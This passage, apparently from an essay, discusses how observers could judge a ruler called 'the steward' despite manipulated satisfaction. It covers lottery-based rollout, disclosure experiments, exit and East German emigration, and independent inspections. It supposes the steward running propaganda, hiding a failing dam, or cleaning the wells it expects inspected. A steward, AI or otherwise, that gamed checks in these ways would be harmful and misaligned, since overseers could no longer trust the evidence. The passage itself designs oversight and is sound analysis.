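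Comparison populations also supply the normal rates an observer needs in Case A. But no comparison population remains if the steward takes over every province, or if its broadcasts cross the border. A legislature that wants to judge a steward later could bring provinces under the steward's rule in different years, in an order drawn by lot. The provinces still waiting would serve as the comparison, and the lottery would keep the steward from starting with those most likely to be pleased. The legislature could not know whether to give the steward the rest until it had seen how well the steward governed the early provinces.

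### Information and disclosure

Researchers could test how much of the 90 per cent depends on what people don't know. They could send a random half of villages the minutes of the old assemblies, the present budgets and reports from the neighbouring province, and then interview everyone. If satisfaction falls to 70 per cent in the villages that received the material and stays at 90 in the others, the steward can't rely on the higher figure.

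The researchers must also make sure people read the material, since Chen and Yang found in Beijing that access to the uncensored internet alone had almost no effect. A steward that ran the experiment itself could send out a thousand pages of accounts, find no change in satisfaction, and claim its people were well informed. An outside body should choose the material, and both the steward and former assembly members should be able to add a page. Otherwise, a fall in satisfaction may show only that one-sided criticism works.

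Even a fair experiment tests only the facts it includes. If the steward has hidden a failing dam from everyone, including the researchers, people will stay satisfied throughout the experiment and until the dam collapses.

Disclosing influence takes less effort, and is easier for the steward to turn into a formality. A general notice isn't enough, because people can learn of an influence and still keep the desire it produced, as some of Crisp's cinema audience might. If the steward publishes a list of its messaging campaigns and satisfaction stays at 90 per cent, people may have good reasons to be satisfied, or they may never have connected the list with their own opinions.

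Before asking about hospital waiting times, an interviewer could tell a random half of respondents that the steward spent two years sending them messages about why long waits are normal. Suppose 75 per cent of the others are satisfied with the waits, but only 50 per cent of those she told are. Some of the difference could be annoyance at having been managed, so she should also ask everyone how long a wait they consider reasonable. If those she told give a much shorter time than the others, the campaign probably lowered people's standards.

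Disclosure is of little use against influence that works openly, such as the loyalty lessons in Ana's third school. An observer then needs reports from people who didn't have those lessons.

### Leaving as evidence

When people can leave, their choice to stay or go is evidence that doesn't depend on what they tell an interviewer. The economist Albert Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, distinguished leaving a bad situation ("exit") from trying to change it by complaining or protesting ("voice"). The stronger the right to leave, the more an observer can learn from people's decision to stay.

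Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978) takes a clear example from Claude Lévi-Strauss's account of the Nambikuara of central Brazil. Families who thought a chief was too demanding, kept too many women for himself or handled food shortages badly could leave and join a band they believed was better run. A chief whose band kept growing had some evidence that he governed well by the standards of the people who joined it.

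Few modern subjects can leave so easily. Hirschman points out that differences in income and wealth make the ability to "vote with one's feet" unequal, and that racial discrimination made it more unequal in the United States. If the steward's province has an open border but a move costs a year's wages, an observer will learn from who leaves mainly what the richer villagers think. An open border also does little for a herder whose animals can't cross it, or for a woman whose husband holds the family's papers.

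According to *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025), a study of emigration from East Germany, 79 per cent of today's autocracies restrict their citizens' freedom to travel abroad, compared with 4 per cent of democracies. A closed border also affects what people say at home. Tietzel and Weber (1994), in *The Economics of the Iron Curtain and the Berlin Wall*, argue that the East German government couldn't have suppressed internal opposition effectively without a ban on leaving. *Before the Wall* (2002) uses the regime's internal archives to show that the exodus before the Wall had weakened its authority at home. If these accounts are right, people's silence is weaker evidence in a ruler's favour when the border is closed, even if it is sincere, because people who can't threaten to leave have less hope of changing anything.

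*A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* examines East Germany's brief easing of its exit rules, which began in late 1983 under international pressure. Applications for exit visas soared, and about 65,200 additional people left. Officials usually rejected a first application to test how serious the applicant was. Applicants and their relatives could lose jobs or university places, and officials showed them reports of miserable conditions in West Germany and letters from refugees who begged to come back.

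Someone who applied under those conditions almost certainly wanted to leave. The study argues that the visa system thereby identified hidden opponents, who would normally have kept quiet and whom the secret police had trouble finding. An observer can likewise treat a risky application as strong evidence of discontent. The absence of an application is only weak evidence of contentment, since someone who wanted to leave might not apply for fear that a brother would lose his job. The same asymmetry appears in Case A, where complaints are informative and satisfaction is not.

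Applications can still overstate some kinds of opposition. The authorities were more likely to release troublemakers, so would-be emigrants left official organisations, flew white ribbons from their car aerials and even broke the law repeatedly. Some of this was genuine protest, but some was a way to get a visa.

Departures also change who remains. If 720 of 1,000 adults are satisfied with the steward and 200 of the 280 dissatisfied adults leave, satisfaction rises from 72 to 90 per cent even though nobody has changed their mind. Governments sometimes want this effect. East Germany used emigration partly to get rid of troublemakers, and crime fell at first in places with more emigration. Observers who cite a satisfaction rate should therefore ask how many people have left since the last survey, and try to interview them.

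The relief in East Germany didn't last. Several years later, illegal attempts to cross the border had become more common in the counties that had lost more people, and petitions about emigration suggest that those left behind increasingly wanted to go too. Officials estimated in an internal report that each permitted departure usually produced one or two new applicants. Emigrants gave their friends contacts in the West, and neighbours learned which tactics had worked. A comparison between counties can't show why any particular person decided to leave, but the pattern means that one year's departures are a poor measure of how many people want to go. If the steward opened the border for the first time, few people might leave in the first year because they knew nobody on the other side, and many more might leave in the third, even if it governed the same way.

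People who stay may also be opponents. Hirschman's 1993 essay *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* recounts how mass flight to the West and growing demonstrations together brought down the East German regime in 1989, although people had mostly experienced the two as alternatives before. Some demonstrators demanded to be let out, while others chanted that they were staying, which they meant to do in order to reform the country.

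Emigrants are valuable witnesses because they have lived under two systems and the ruler can't easily punish them. But they have usually made large sacrifices to move, and Hirschman thought this puts them under strong pressure to like the new country and to remember the old one as worse than ever. He illustrates this with a joke about two German immigrants who meet in New York. One asks whether the other is happy there, and the other replies, "I am happy, aber glücklich bin ich nicht" ("but happy I am not"). The joke depends on the English word having come to mean less than the German one.

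Hirschman was writing about the United States and offers no survey evidence, so his argument is not enough reason to discount emigrants' testimony by a fixed amount. Asking emigrants about facts that others can check, such as how often the clinic had medicine, is safer than asking them which country is better. People who changed countries because of a lottery or a redrawn border would be better judges of that, since they have no decision to justify.

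Rulers don't always learn from departures either. Hirschman suggests that when people leave a band after a quarrel, those who remain are probably glad to see them go, whereas a band that loses members to a better-run neighbour is more likely to improve. A steward that knew only how many people had left couldn't tell which kind of departure it was seeing. It could ask people why they left, but those with relatives still in the province would answer an independent office more frankly.

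### Measured conditions and narrower questions

Adaptation affects independent measurement of conditions less than any other safeguard. Suppose that inspectors find safe drinking water in 90 per cent of villages under good rulers and 30 per cent under bad ones. If an inspector tests the water in one randomly chosen village and finds it safe, the likelihood ratio is 3, and an observer who began at even odds should now be 75 per cent confident that the ruler is good. Because villagers' adaptation to their ruler doesn't affect the test result, this holds even in Case B, where no survey could change the observer's confidence.

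The inspectors have to choose the villages, keep the samples and publish the results without needing the steward's permission. They also have to measure things the steward doesn't expect, since a steward that knows which wells they will test can clean those wells. A rainy decade or a foreign charity may also have made the water safe, so the comparison with other provinces is still necessary.

Measurements of water and schooling also do not cover the assemblies, so investigators still need the earlier check on political control. They should search the steward's records for plans that changed because villagers objected.

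Surveys are still useful if their questions are narrower. A person asked "Are you satisfied with the water supply?" may judge it by whatever standard she has come to accept. Asking "On how many days last month did you have no water?" leaves much less room for that standard, though she may forget some of the days. Such questions work only for things people see for themselves. Olken's villagers, for example, noticed inflated prices but seldom missing gravel.

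A specific question can also reveal a loss that a general one misses. An interviewer might ask a villager who is satisfied with how the province is run whether she wanted the steward to change any decision in the past year, whom she told and what happened. If she wanted a bridge repaired but told nobody because she didn't know whom to tell, that answer is better evidence of what she lost along with the assembly than her satisfaction with the province is.
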